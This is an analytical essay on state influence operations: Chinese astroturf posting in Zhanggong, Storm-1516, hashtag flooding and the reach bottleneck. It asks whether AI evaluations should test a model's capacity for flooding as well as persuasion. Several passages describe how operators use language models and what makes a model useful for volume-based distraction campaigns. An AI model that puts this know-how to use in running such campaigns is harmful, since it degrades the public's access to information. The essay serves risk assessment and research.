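To reach their figure of 448 million posts for 2013, King and colleagues started with the 30,215 leaked posts from a single year. The emails mentioned 202 of the 1,031 Zhanggong accounts that fitted their rule, so they assumed that the emails also contained the same fraction of the posts:

30,215 × 1,031 ÷ 202 ≈ 154,000 posts in Zhanggong.

About 62% of the district's 468,461 residents used the internet, which gives 0.53 posts per user. The team applied this rate to Jiangxi and then scaled the result up to China's 618 million internet users.

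The last step seems to contain an error. The calculation uses about 20 million internet users for Jiangxi when scaling up from the district to the province, but 14.68 million when scaling up from the province to the country. Using the same figure in both steps would give a national total of 0.53 × 618 million, or about 328 million. Both totals depend on the assumption that the rest of China posts at the same rate as one district, so only their rough size is reliable.

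King and colleagues write that the government fabricates about one in 178 posts on commercial social media sites, but this figure also needs correcting. It is roughly what they would get by dividing the 80 billion posts that people write on those sites each year by all 448 million fabricated posts. By their own estimate, more than half of the fabricated posts are on government websites. The other 212 million make up about one in 380 posts on commercial sites.

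Hardly anyone would notice those posts if the government spread them evenly over the year, but the commenters in Zhanggong posted in bursts. The eight largest bursts contained about 35,000 of the 43,757 posts. One burst came after deadly riots in 2013 in Shanshan, on the other side of the country. At 5:30 p.m. the district office sent an email that highlighted three popular posts about the region and described the riots as terrorism. By 8:00 p.m. it had told the city government that it had produced hundreds of posts, on subjects such as local economic development and the "China Dream", President Xi Jinping's slogan for national renewal.

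### What the government wanted

King and colleagues infer that the government uses these posts to head off collective action, meaning protests and other gatherings outside its control. Their earlier research found that Chinese censors leave a lot of criticism of officials online but delete posts that might bring people onto the streets. The researchers think the commenters follow the same policy. Criticism is useful to the central government because it shows which local officials are doing badly, and fake praise for those officials would spoil the information. One more complaint also adds little to the danger of revolt when everybody already has plenty to complain about, but people are more likely to act if they learn that others are already gathering.

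This would also explain why the commenters don't argue. Replying to a critic tends to annoy the critic and prolong the argument, whereas changing the subject may end it.

The emails give this theory some direct support. The propaganda office told commenters to "promote unity and stability through positive publicity" and to guide opinion during "emergency events", a term Chinese officials use for protests, among other things. The timing of the posts is weaker evidence than it first appears. Only two of the eight bursts, totalling about 4,600 posts, followed an unexpected event: the Shanshan riots and an explosion at a railway station in Urumqi. The largest burst by far, with more than 18,000 posts about veterans and martyrs, came at Qingming, the festival when families tend their ancestors' graves. King and colleagues point out that people have often protested at Qingming and that officials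 had orders to be vigilant, but a propaganda office would probably praise martyrs on a day for honouring the dead even if it weren't worried about protests. Other bursts coincided with party meetings, a new public holiday and the anniversary of a subsidy.

King and colleagues consider the possibility that the commenters were just doing routine propaganda, along with several others. Cheerful posts might put people in a good mood that extends to the government, though the researchers doubt the effect is large. The posts might be meant to dilute criticism, but they are about unrelated subjects, so they don't change the balance of opinion on the issue people are criticising. They might also be meant to show people that the government is watching, but the public can't tell which posts are the government's.

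Batke and Edelson dispute the wider claim that Chinese internet censorship is mainly meant to prevent collective action. They argue that the country's leaders want to change what citizens know and even what they think. The same posts fit both accounts. A tribute to a martyr could distract readers from a riot that day and also make them more patriotic over ten years.

King and colleagues' firmest finding is that the commenters didn't argue. The Shanshan emails are also strong evidence that the district sometimes tried to distract people. It is much less certain that distraction was the programme's main purpose, because the researchers had to infer intentions largely from what the posts said and when they appeared. Their best evidence comes from one district in 2013 and 2014, and they acknowledge that other bodies, such as the police and the Communist Youth League, may run separate operations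 that work differently. They also didn't measure whether the posts distracted anyone.

### From censorship research to AI tests

Suppose that on an ordinary evening people in the fertiliser town write 300 posts about the town, and 120 of them concern the accident. The accident's share of conversation, meaning the fraction of posts about a subject that carry a given story, is 40%. The district's accounts then add 1,200 posts about the stadium and the fire crews. The share falls to

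120 ÷ (300 + 1,200) = 8%,

although nobody has deleted or answered any of the 120 posts. If the stadium posts were twice as persuasive, the share would still be 8%. It would change if there were more of them, or if they appeared a week later, after people had lost interest in the accident. The 8% is a share of posts, and the fall in attention could be smaller or larger, because platforms choose which posts people see.

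An operator who works like this needs a model with different abilities from the ones that win debates. The model has to produce many posts, because a few won't crowd anything out. The posts have to arrive while people are still talking about the accident; Zhanggong took two and a half hours. Their wording has to vary, or residents will notice 1,200 supposed neighbours posting the same sentence. The model also has to coordinate many accounts so that they push a few themes at once without obviously copying each other. Whether it can do these things depends partly on the software around it, and can't be tested by having it talk with a paid volunteer.

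The argument for testing these abilities has four premises:

1. Important operators often want to change the subject or bury information, rather than change beliefs.
2. Posts can do this without convincing anybody.
3. These operators are short of something that a model can supply.
4. A model's persuasion score is a poor guide to how well it can supply it.

If all four are true, a developer who tests only persuasion could release a model that is very useful to such operators without realising it.

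The claim about operators' aims may not hold outside China. The Chinese government can delete posts and block websites, so it may have less need to argue than a foreign agency or an opposition party. Roberts expects flooding to be relatively common in democracies, but only evidence about other operators can test that. Even in China, the claim is about how often operators distract people, and officials sometimes use a flood to persuade, as they did with the chemical plant.

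Researchers also haven't proven that posts can distract people without convincing them of anything. King and colleagues think that large bursts of irrelevant posts must distract at least some people, because attention is limited. That is plausible, but readers might scroll past a tribute to a martyr as easily as past an advertisement. Roberts told The Monkey Cage that flooding in the United States seems to affect what people read and share, while researchers still disagree about whether it affects votes.

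Persuasion scores may be a poor guide to how useful a model is for flooding, because a model that is better at persuasion isn't necessarily better at everything else. Writing a cheerful post about a stadium is easy, so a small, cheap model that argues badly may do it as well as the best one. An operator who needs thousands of posts will care more about price and speed than about how well the model argues. The post-training experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also show that a developer can make a model more persuasive without making it larger, so persuasiveness doesn't depend only on general ability.

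The weakest premise is probably that operators lack something a model can supply. The leaked emails contain about 83 posts a day for the year King and colleagues used in their estimate, fewer than one for every two agencies involved. Their estimate for the whole district is only about 420 a day. Civil servants wrote these posts alongside their other work, and they managed the surge after the Shanshan riots without AI. A model might save them some time, but there is no sign that they were short of text. It could help more if an operator doesn't have hundreds of government offices, such as a marketing firm with ten employees, but the firm would also need accounts to post from and people who will see the posts.

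## The case that AI changes little because reach is the scarce resource

A post that nobody sees can't persuade or distract anybody. Operators had plenty of text before language models existed, but most of them struggled to find an audience for it. If that is still true, AI has made text easier to produce without solving their main problem. Evaluators would then learn little about the danger by testing how well a model argues or how much it can write.

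### Cost reduction without new capability

In *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that getting disinformation into people's feeds costs far more than creating it, and that AI does not reduce that cost. In a shorter version, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, they write that "the bottleneck has always been distributing disinformation, not generating it". They accept that AI makes disinformation much cheaper to create and may help operators sound more natural to foreign audiences.

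Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a marketing firm has £10,000 for a campaign and spends £500 of it on writing and the rest on accounts, advertisements and staff to run them. If a model makes the writing free, the same money buys

10,000 ÷ 9,500 ≈ 1.05

times as much campaign. In general, if writing takes up a fraction *w* of the budget and the firm keeps the same mix of text and distribution, free writing multiplies the size of the campaign by 1 ÷ (1 − *w*). The result is 1.05 when *w* is 5% and 2 when *w* is 50%. A better writing model can't raise this limit, because the writing is already free.

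Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is a 2023 hoax that used an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon. The image was poor, with fence bars that blurred into each other, and the local fire department soon debunked it, but it briefly moved the stock market. The hoaxer could instead have used Photoshop, an old photograph of a real bombing or ten minutes of a digital artist's time. Kapoor and Narayanan think the hoax spread because the account had a blue tick, which made it look like a real news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers reposted it.

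Their argument only covers harms that require a large audience. They are more worried about voice-cloning scams, because a scammer who imitates a couple's son on the phone only has to reach the couple. For disinformation, they think that watermarks and AI detectors address the wrong problem and that platforms should strengthen defences such as fact-checking. By the same reasoning, testers might learn more from measuring how easily a new account can find an audience on a platform than from measuring what a model can write.

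A reader commenting below the shorter version objected that AI offers more than savings, because it can tailor disinformation to each person and keep talking to them. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues partly support this. Conversations did change people's minds, but using personal information added little. An operator still has to get people to start these conversations.

### Supply, demand and limited attention

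Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at what people want to read. They argue that a larger supply of misinformation would increase its spread only if it had been scarce before, or if people had wanted misinformation that they couldn't find. Neither seems to be true. False stories are plentiful and usually free, but the average internet user reads very few of them. A small group of very active users does most of the reading. They differ from other users in their strong partisanship or low trust in institutions, rather than in their access to misinformation. Similarly, conspiracy theories are easy to find online in every country, but they are more popular in more corrupt ones.

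They also argue that AI can improve the quality of reliable news as well as misinformation, and that people already see far more reliable news. They estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable content to tip the balance toward misinformation.

They also answer the worry that operators will "flood the zone". Only so many things can go viral because people's attention is limited, and AI doesn't give them more of it. So most of the extra material will go unread, as most misinformation already does.

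This argument is a better answer to persuasion by false stories than to distraction. The stadium posts in the fertiliser town are true, and residents who would never look for a conspiracy theory may read about the new stadium. Limited attention can also help an operator. If people can't read more than they do now, every post that reaches them displaces something else. Roberts starts from the same fact about attention and concludes that flooding works, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the extra posts reach anyone.

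Simon and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media, and that AI might do more harm elsewhere. The operator in the Central African Republic whom Anthropic caught may be a case they missed. He already had a radio station, so he had an audience and needed something to broadcast every day. For an operator like him, writing may be a large part of the work, and using AI to write could help a lot.

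### What campaigns with AI have achieved

The 2024 elections were the first big test of these predictions. Simon and Altay (2025) conclude in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that AI did not have the outsized effects many people had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reviews nine campaigns that used AI: four pro-Russian, four pro-Chinese or probably from China, and one pro-Indian. The report, written for Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, compares these campaigns with predictions Goldstein and colleagues made in early 2023, which included larger campaigns and more convincing content.

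The campaigns had become faster and larger, but their content was still poor. CopyCop, a Russian operation that uses language models to rewrite real news articles, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Several of its sites often carried nearly identical headlines, and its operators sometimes left their instructions to the model in the published text. A network that Graphika calls Falsos Amigos used 11 websites to republish articles from Chinese state television, with AI-written summaries and no credit to the source. Some of the pictures still had the broadcaster's logo.

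Few real people responded to these operations, judging by public counts such as likes and comments. Doppelganger's fake news sites rarely attracted anyone who wasn't already pro-Kremlin. Accounts linked to Sneer Review, which posted AI-written comments under other people's posts, got hardly any response except from other fake accounts.

Two of the cases fit the argument less well. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 YouTube channels praising China, got 120 million views on some 4,500 videos, or about 27,000 each. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy point out that some videos had no comments and others had comments that were probably fake. But people who watch a video without commenting still spend time on it, so the channels may have reached a lot of people if most of the views were real. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, reported that CopyCop had achieved very high visibility,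 even though its posts got little engagement.

The sample probably makes AI-assisted campaigns look worse than they are. It contains only exposed operations, and investigators catch careless operators more easily than careful ones. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also say that mass-produced content distracts audiences, but likes and comments don't measure distraction.

Their study is a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* has more recent figures, from thousands of fake pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X. These accounts halved their posting between 2024 and 2026, while text was getting cheaper to produce. They used more images, and the pro-Russian ones wrote in more languages. The typical account still got only one like, share or other response for every 3 to 50 posts. The exceptions were about 15 pro-Russian accounts a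 year, each with tens of thousands of followers, which averaged 17 to 22 responses per post.

This is good evidence for the bottleneck argument, because operators who were short of text should have posted more once it became easy to produce. They may have cut back partly to avoid X's bot detection, but that would also mean that posting more didn't benefit them. However, the company, which sells this kind of analysis, left out short-lived accounts that push a single story, which an operator would be most likely to use for a flood.

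Other reports from 2026 suggest that AI is starting to help with more than writing. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times report, says that Iran, China and groups in Israel used hundreds of AI agents to open fake accounts on several platforms and post from them with very little human help. The campaigns were crude. Senator Mark Warner told Bloomberg that AI tools help foreign operators plan operations and choose audiences (Drozdiak, 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*). If AI also lowers the cost of running accounts and finding audiences, the fraction *w* has to include those costs too, and the possible gain is larger than Kapoor and Narayanan assumed.

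AI can write posts for a new account, but the account starts with no followers. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) warns against treating evidence of effort as evidence of impact. She wrote this after X announced that it had found a Chinese network of about 200,000 fake accounts. Her example is six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 American midterms and that Twitter exposed a month before ChatGPT came out. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) got no likes. The operators evidently had more than enough text without ChatGPT.

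In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, a review published in Lawfare that October, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but thinks it is still unclear whether they influence public opinion. A Russia-linked operation from the same year shows that better production need not bring a large audience. Its operators used ChatGPT to build a fake research institute, complete with papers and a list of real experts who had never agreed to be on it. The Council on Foreign Relations, some of whose experts were on the list, considers the institute a technical advance but reports that its posts reached few people.

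### Ranked feeds and open queues

How much volume matters depends on how a platform decides what to show people. In the fertiliser town, the district's 1,200 posts cut the accident's share of conversation from 40% to 8%. But suppose the platform ranks posts by engagement. Each of the residents' 300 posts, including the 120 about the accident, gets 200 views, while each of the district's posts, which come from accounts without followers, gets only two. The accident's share of views, which was also 40% at first, is then still

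(120 × 200) ÷ (300 × 200 + 1,200 × 2) ≈ 38%.

Even 12,000 extra posts would reduce it only to 29%, and the platform would probably notice that many. The argument is strong in this setting, where most of the extra text is wasted.

Ranking by engagement can also help an operator. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that on platforms like TikTok, a video's reach depends on its content rather than on who posted it, and that some AI-made videos have had tens of millions of views. They discuss these videos as entertainment rather than as a threat. But an operator who only wants to change the subject can post entertainment, which may be easier than getting people to watch propaganda.

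Volume also gives an operator more chances to get lucky. If each post has a 1 in 10,000 chance of spreading widely, independently of the others, 100 posts have about a 1% chance of producing at least one hit, and 10,000 posts have a 63% chance. Among the 705,864 tweets in DiResta's example, one got 31,303 engagements. In practice the chances aren't independent, because platforms penalise accounts that post spam, and rewriting a dull theme 10,000 times doesn't make it interesting. But where luck plays a big part, an operator can gain some reach by posting more cheap text.

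The argument is weaker where posts appear in chronological order. On a hashtag page that shows the newest 20 posts, about 8 would concern the accident before the district joined in, and fewer than 2 afterwards, even if nobody liked the district's posts. The same goes for a comment section sorted by date, or a public consultation in which officials have to read every submission. Operators do use such openings. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, for example, describes an Iranian operation that included mass commenting. Comments can also reach the audience of whatever they appear under. But the pro-Russian campaign Operation Undercut hijacked hashtags and still got no visible traction during Moldova's 2025 election, according to Sadek and Fulde-Hardy. Engagement figures don't measure whether it made those hashtags less useful to other people.

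A page may not need human readers to have influence, since chatbots retrieve obscure pages. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked video. The Global Disinformation Index found that two models repeated contested or false pro-Kremlin claims in about 70% of answers on thinly covered topics.

Low engagement is a sign of failure only if the operator wanted engagement. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, write that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about. That aim still requires reach, because people can't talk about a story they haven't seen. Burying other people's posts under a hashtag doesn't require reach, because a post with no likes takes up as much room on the page as a popular one.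 So the lack of likes in Graphika's cases is evidence against persuasion and most distraction, but it is much weaker evidence of whether an operator made something harder to find.

### What would refute the argument

The argument would fail if somebody measured a case in which extra volume alone reduced attention to the target information or made it harder to find. A fake video with millions of views wouldn't be enough, since its content or a famous account might have made it spread. A count of posts wouldn't be enough either, because it shows only the operation's effort.

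A clean test in the fertiliser town would keep the district's accounts, followers and advertising budget the same, and raise the number of posts from 50 a day to 1,000 in randomly chosen weeks. If residents saw fewer posts about the accident in the busy weeks, or took longer to find the inspector's report, volume would have had an effect without any extra spending on reach. If nothing changed, even on pages that list posts by date, the case for testing how well models can flood would be much weaker.

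Even if research so far has found few such cases, that wouldn't settle the question, because few people have looked. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed 86 papers and reports on how generative AI might harm the information environment, and only nine claimed to measure any impact.

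## Do operators want to change beliefs or change the subject?

The Zhanggong emails show how officials in one Chinese district addressed their own citizens more than ten years ago. An agency trying to influence people abroad often wants another government to do something specific, such as stop sending weapons to Ukraine, so it may have more reason to argue than those officials did.

### Eleven stories about the Zelenskys

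A Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 spreads invented news stories. It plants a story, for instance on a website that imitates a Western newspaper, then pays social media influencers to repeat it until people who don't know where it came from share it too. Researchers call this narrative laundering. In *State-sponsored agenda setting*, Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) measured how conversation on X changed after the campaign released 11 such stories between July 2023 and December 2024. They work at Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, which helped expose the campaign in 2023. All 11 stories claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine or his wife, Olena Zelenska, had bought something extravagant, such as a yacht, a French vineyard or a Bugatti, and implied that Western aid had paid for it.

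In one story, Zelenska bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery in New York. Linvill told Dean Jackson of Tech Policy Press that nobody had used the word "Cartier" in connection with Zelensky before, and that nobody could discuss the story without it. A post that contains both names is therefore almost certainly about the story. A story that Zelensky was hiding Ukraine's losses would have used the same words as ordinary war reporting, so a keyword count couldn't have separated the two. Distinctive words also made the study cheap, because the team mostly needed only counts of matching posts, which commercial monitoring services can supply without the posts themselves.

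For each story, the team calculated

share = posts that name either Zelensky and contain the story's keywords ÷ all posts that name either Zelensky.

They did this for the four weeks before the story's release, the week starting on the release day, and the four weeks after that. They then compared each story's later weeks with its earlier ones. The table shows the average changes in percentage points. The last column uses Google's index of search interest.

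| Period | X posts with the story's keywords | X posts implying that Zelensky is corrupt | Searches for Zelensky with the story's keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level before release | Under 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Release week | +7.6 | +6.8 | +5.3 |
| One week later | +0.9 | −0.6 | +2.5 |
| Two weeks later | +1.6 | −0.6 | +0.8 |

Linvill rounds the 7.6% to "about 8%" of the conversation. X carried about 75,000 posts a day about the Zelenskys, so 7.6% of an average week would be about 40,000 posts. The later changes on X are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, except for the 0.9-point change one week after release.

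The corruption column shows that the share of posts about corruption rose from about 10% to 17%. This suggests that the stories added accusations, because the share would have stayed the same if people who already called Zelensky corrupt had merely switched to talking about yachts. The team had a language model classify 40,000 randomly chosen posts to get these figures. The model was usually right when it labelled a post as implying corruption, but it missed about four in ten of the posts that human coders gave that label. These misses matter less for the rise than for the percentages themselves, unless the model recognised the invented stories more easily than other accusations.

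No single story lasted long, but the campaign kept releasing new ones. Eleven weeks at 6.8 extra points, spread over the study's 78 weeks, come to

11 × 6.8 ÷ 78 ≈ 1 point,

which makes accusations of corruption about a tenth more common than they would otherwise have been. Warren and colleagues go further and suggest that if the campaign's other stories did equally well, it influenced 7 to 10% of the conversation about its chosen topics throughout the period. That is probably too high, because investigators are more likely to notice a story that spreads than one that nobody shares.

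The evidence suggests that fake accounts did not write many of the posts. The French agency VIGINUM found no widespread use of bots to promote Storm-1516's stories. When the Clemson team removed posts from the fifth of users with the fewest followers, the effects stayed the same or grew. The rise in Google searches also suggests that real people were curious.

### What a share of conversation leaves out

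A keyword count doesn't distinguish a joke about Zelensky's Bugatti from an angry post by somebody who believes the story. It also counts posts rather than readers, and the share of the conversation it finds depends on how much else people are posting. About 8,000 posts would make up 7.6% of the conversation in a week as quiet as the quietest day in the study, but only 1.5% in an average week.

The share can also rise without displacing anything. If people write 1,000 posts about Zelensky's handling of the war and others add 80 about his yacht, the yacht makes up 7.4% of the conversation, even though people wrote just as much about the war. So the study is good evidence that an operation can put a story into a conversation, but it doesn't show that the operation distracted anyone. People were also still discussing Zelensky, and the stories changed which of his supposed qualities they discussed.

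Linvill told Jackson that the Russians "aren't trying to target necessarily beliefs" and want to change the conversation. That may be right, but the study measures what the campaign achieved, and its aims are harder to infer. The story about a stolen fortune was an accusation, and the influencers took it to communities that wanted to believe it, which suggests that the operators did care about belief.

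Warren and colleagues describe how changing what people talk about could affect policy without persuading the public. Politicians often take up subjects that their supporters are discussing, so a politician who sees many posts about Ukrainian corruption may conclude that voters care about it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, linked to the yacht story and called funding Ukraine a corrupt scheme. This route still changes a belief, but it is a politician's belief about what voters think, so an experiment that measures ordinary readers' attitudes would not detect the change.

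### Operations with a vote or policy in view

Storm-1516's later targets suggest that it wants particular political results. *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, examines 45 Storm-1516 campaigns against Armenia and its leaders, with stories on subjects ranging from assassinations to marriage scandals. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) reports that Storm-1516 used another set of stories to try to undermine international trust in the Baltic states' ability to defend themselves and support Ukraine. In Lawfare, the Clemson team describe a fake video, which they attribute to Storm-1516, that appeared nearly two weeks before the 2024 American presidential election.

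The link to the Russian state is fairly strong in this case. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), Ukrainian intelligence says that a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, paid for the group's servers and AI tools, and names the officer who coordinates the group. Meduza also reports that the group produced fake stories twice as fast in early 2026 as a year earlier. The European Union has sanctioned John Mark Dougan, an American living in Russia who it believes supported the group. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, quotes the EU's reasons, which include influencing elections, discrediting politicians and manipulating public discourse. Dougan denies any links to the Russian government.

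Changing beliefs and changing the subject can serve the same goal. An operator who wants a candidate to lose can get voters to think badly of her, get them to talk about her marriage instead of her policies, or bore her supporters until they stay at home. So we can't tell whether an operation relies on persuasion or distraction just from knowing that it targets an election.

Russian operators seem to have mixed these approaches in 2016. Most research on their fake American accounts has focused on divisive political messages, but Cirone and Hobbs (2022), in *Asymmetric flooding as a tool for foreign influence on social media*, found that left-leaning accounts also posted large volumes of entertainment. They argue that this resembled how authoritarian governments distract their own citizens and could have counteracted efforts to mobilise people. Among foreign operations, this is the closest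 parallel to the Zhanggong posts. However, entertainment also attracts followers and makes a fake account look like an ordinary person's, so the operators may have used it to build an audience for later political posts.

### Hashtags under a flood of posts

During protests, operators have sometimes tried to make a conversation unusable instead of adding a story to it. On 5 and 6 December 2011, Russians who disputed the results of a parliamentary election were using Twitter hashtags such as #триумфальная, named after the Moscow square where they had gathered. Thomas, Grier and Paxson (2012), in *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship*, used Twitter's internal records to identify 25,860 fake accounts that posted 440,793 tweets aimed at 20 hashtags, at up to 1,846 tweets a minute. The fake accounts wrote about a third of all tweets posted on those two days by accounts that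 had used the hashtags. Most of the fake tweets on the second day were incomprehensible, with some political jeering mixed in.

The flood worked much better on people who sorted their search results by time. Twitter's default search, which favoured popular tweets and those from people similar to the user, returned 53% fewer of the fake accounts' tweets than the newest-first search. The five most recent results in the default search, where users were most likely to look, contained 64% fewer.

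Thomas and colleagues call the attacker "unknown". The connections among the accounts suggest that a single party controlled them all, and some had been mocking an anti-corruption blogger since May, so the motive was almost certainly political. But the attacker had probably bought the accounts from a commercial supplier and was using hijacked computers around the world. Only 1% of the fake accounts' logins came from Russia, compared with 56% of real users' logins. Maxim Goncharov of the security company Trend Micro told ABC News that pro-Kremlin activists were to blame, but such activists may act without orders from the Kremlin.

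The same tactic appeared elsewhere. *Five Incidents, One Theme* (Verkamp and Gupta, 2013) compares floods of political hashtags in Russia, Syria and Mexico with two related to China. In every case, the accounts were registered in blocks and had automatically generated names, which is good evidence of coordination but doesn't show who paid. In a Chinese case from 2012, about 1,700 accounts wrote some 600,000 spam tweets. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship, spam made up 73% of tweets in that case but only 6% in Syria. The Syrian hashtag is therefore a weak example of a conversation drowned by volume, whatever its attackers intended.

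The best-known case may not have been an operation. In November 2022 a fire in Urumqi killed ten people, and many blamed China's Covid restrictions for hindering the victims' escape. Protests followed in several cities. People who searched Twitter for those cities' names in Chinese found page after page of escort ads. The Washington Post's *Twitter grapples with Chinese spam obscuring news of protests* (2022) reported that accounts silent for months or years had suddenly started posting, and that researchers thought the aim was to reduce the flow of news about the protests.

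*Content Moderation Survivor Bias*, by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, disputes this. Thiel points out that platforms take several days to remove spam, so recent spam looks more plentiful than old spam. Suppose spammers post 50,000 tweets every day and Twitter removes half of them within five days. Somebody who searches on Sunday evening will find 25,000 from Monday and 50,000 from Sunday, and may think the spam has doubled.

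To check, Thiel's team searched for the names of 39 cities several times. When they repeated their first search on 8 December, the peak they had seen on 28 November had shrunk by almost half. A longer search showed that such spam had been common before the fire. It was even heavier in early December, when the protests had largely ended and a government trying to hide them would have had little reason to arrange it. Thiel also argues that a government would have targeted the protesters' hashtags, but that is less convincing, because people looking for news of a protest may well search for the city's name.

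The spam did bury posts about the protests, but Thiel found no evidence that anybody intended this and thinks the spammers were selling something. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) supports his view. It found more than a thousand spam accounts in searches in May 2024, when advertisements for sexual services still filled the results for Chinese city names. Researchers who infer an operator's aim from the effect of a flood can therefore mistake commercial spam for deliberate censorship.

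### Russian bots and their unknown owners

*Why Botter* (Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues, 2022) is a more systematic study of what triggers political bots, which are accounts run by software. It followed 1,516 pro-government bots on Russian Twitter from 2015 to 2018. It compared their reactions to street protests with at least 1,000 participants and to 24 days on which opposition leaders and sympathetic media tweeted at least five times as much as usual. The bots should have reacted most to the protests if their owners mainly wanted to keep people off the streets, and most to the surges in tweets if their owners wanted to stop the opposition from dominating the conversation.

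The bots tweeted more on both kinds of day, but the increase was 2.7 times as large during the online surges. Stukal and colleagues conclude that these bots served mainly to control what people discussed online. The change was small, about one extra tweet per bot, or some 1,500 a day for the whole group. The detection method is more likely to catch simple bots, and more sophisticated ones may behave differently.

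Stukal and colleagues don't claim to know who ran the bots. A politician or businessman might run them to show loyalty to the Kremlin and get favours in return. In that case, his main audience is an official in Moscow, and he may not care whether the bots persuade or distract anyone, as long as the official hears about them.

### Evidence that governments do try to persuade

The Zhanggong commenters were civil servants, but private companies now do much of this work in China. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes how the Communist Party came to believe that controlling online discussion required technology beyond the state's capacity, and brought companies into its censorship, surveillance and propaganda. One of these companies, GoLaxy, appears much more interested in persuasion than the Zhanggong office was.

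Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, describe internal GoLaxy documents that their team at Vanderbilt University uncovered in 2025. The documents describe a system that collects people's social media posts, builds a profile of each person and engages them through invented personas that adapt to the target. Goldstein told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that he noticed material on measuring sentiment and inferred that "someone is trying to convince someone else to have a certain view". In a Salt Lake Tribune essay (2025), the two researchers add that the system tailors its content to a person's values, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities.

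This is strong evidence that somebody in China is interested in persuading individuals, but weaker evidence that the government has adopted the method. A company that sells influence has reason to exaggerate its abilities. GoLaxy denies that it built a bot network or tools for profiling individuals, and says no government agency controls it. Defense One (2025) reports that the company was founded by a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, and that researchers say it has run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan. It also reports that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control. The profiles may also be less useful than they seem, since personal information added less than half a point to persuasion in the British experiments. Those experiments tested only single conversations, though, and a persona could befriend somebody over several months.

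Chinese state media argue openly, under their own names. *The Art of Storytelling in Authoritarian Regimes* (2025) quotes their Weibo posts that deal directly with the war in Ukraine, including one that criticises those who keep "adding fuel to the fire while blaming others for not putting it out". There is much less evidence that anonymous commenters argue, and the suspected commenters in Zhanggong and other counties rarely did.

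Arguments may be more common where the Chinese government can't delete its critics' posts. *The Dynamics of Political Narratives During the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* (2023) found that critics of the Chinese state dominated Chinese-language Twitter, where critics and supporters promoted competing narratives about the war. But the researchers sorted accounts by the views they expressed, and many of the supporters may have been ordinary people.

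Russia's domestic propaganda also addresses the war directly. Distraction would be a poor way to get young men to enlist. Re: Russia's *Bots On Russian Social Media* counts 7.3 million comments by about 120,000 bots on VKontakte, a Russian social network, in 2023. It also describes how the network was used to send pro-war content to school and kindergarten groups.

### How operators judge their own success

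An operator's internal reports can be a poor guide to its aims, because staff tend to report whatever is easy to count. During the Cold War, the KGB planted false stories in foreign newspapers and counted how many appeared. According to notes that its former archivist Vasili Mitrokhin made from its files, the agency claimed to have planted 3,789 articles in Indian newspapers in 1972. That number would have impressed a superior in Moscow, but it doesn't measure how many Indians read the articles, believed them or changed their vote. Someone who had only the KGB's records might wrongly conclude that its goal was simply to get articles published.

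Repetition is a somewhat better measure because it includes people the operator doesn't pay. *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) traces Storm-1516's methods back to Operation Denver, in which the KGB and its East German counterpart spread the story that the United States had created AIDS. *The impact of Kremlin disinformation* (2024), from Hybrid CoE, a European research centre in Helsinki, treats repetition of a narrative as an indicator of success for present-day campaigns. The Clemson study applies the same idea much more carefully, comparing each story with a baseline. Even so, Storm-1516's managers could report 8% of the conversation as a success whether or not Ukraine lost any votes in Congress as a result.

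Modern technology has made such figures easier to fake. Stukal and colleagues report that the Kremlin has pressed Russia's regional governors to pay more attention to social media, and that their staff, who often lack the skills to attract real followers, inflate the numbers with bots. Bots made up between 13% and 63% of most governors' Instagram followers. The Zhanggong commenters also seem to have reported their most cheerful posts to their superiors. In both cases, employees who seem to be trying to influence the public may partly be trying to satisfy their bosses.

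### Where each aim is more likely

Distraction makes most sense for a government that is already in power and faces anger at home, because it doesn't need to win an argument that people have stopped having. The leaked Chinese posts are the best evidence for this, and the Russian bots' reaction to opposition tweets also supports it. In the fertiliser town, the district officials would be happy with an election in which nobody mentioned the accident. Their opponents would need people to keep talking about it and to blame the officials.

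Persuasion is more useful than distraction to an operator who needs people to do something they wouldn't otherwise do, such as enlist, vote out a leader or cut off aid. Storm-1516 attacks the reputations of particular people and countries for this reason, and it seeks attention as part of that effort. An operator who only needs people to stay at home can use either approach, which may be why the Russian accounts of 2016 posted both political attacks and entertainment.

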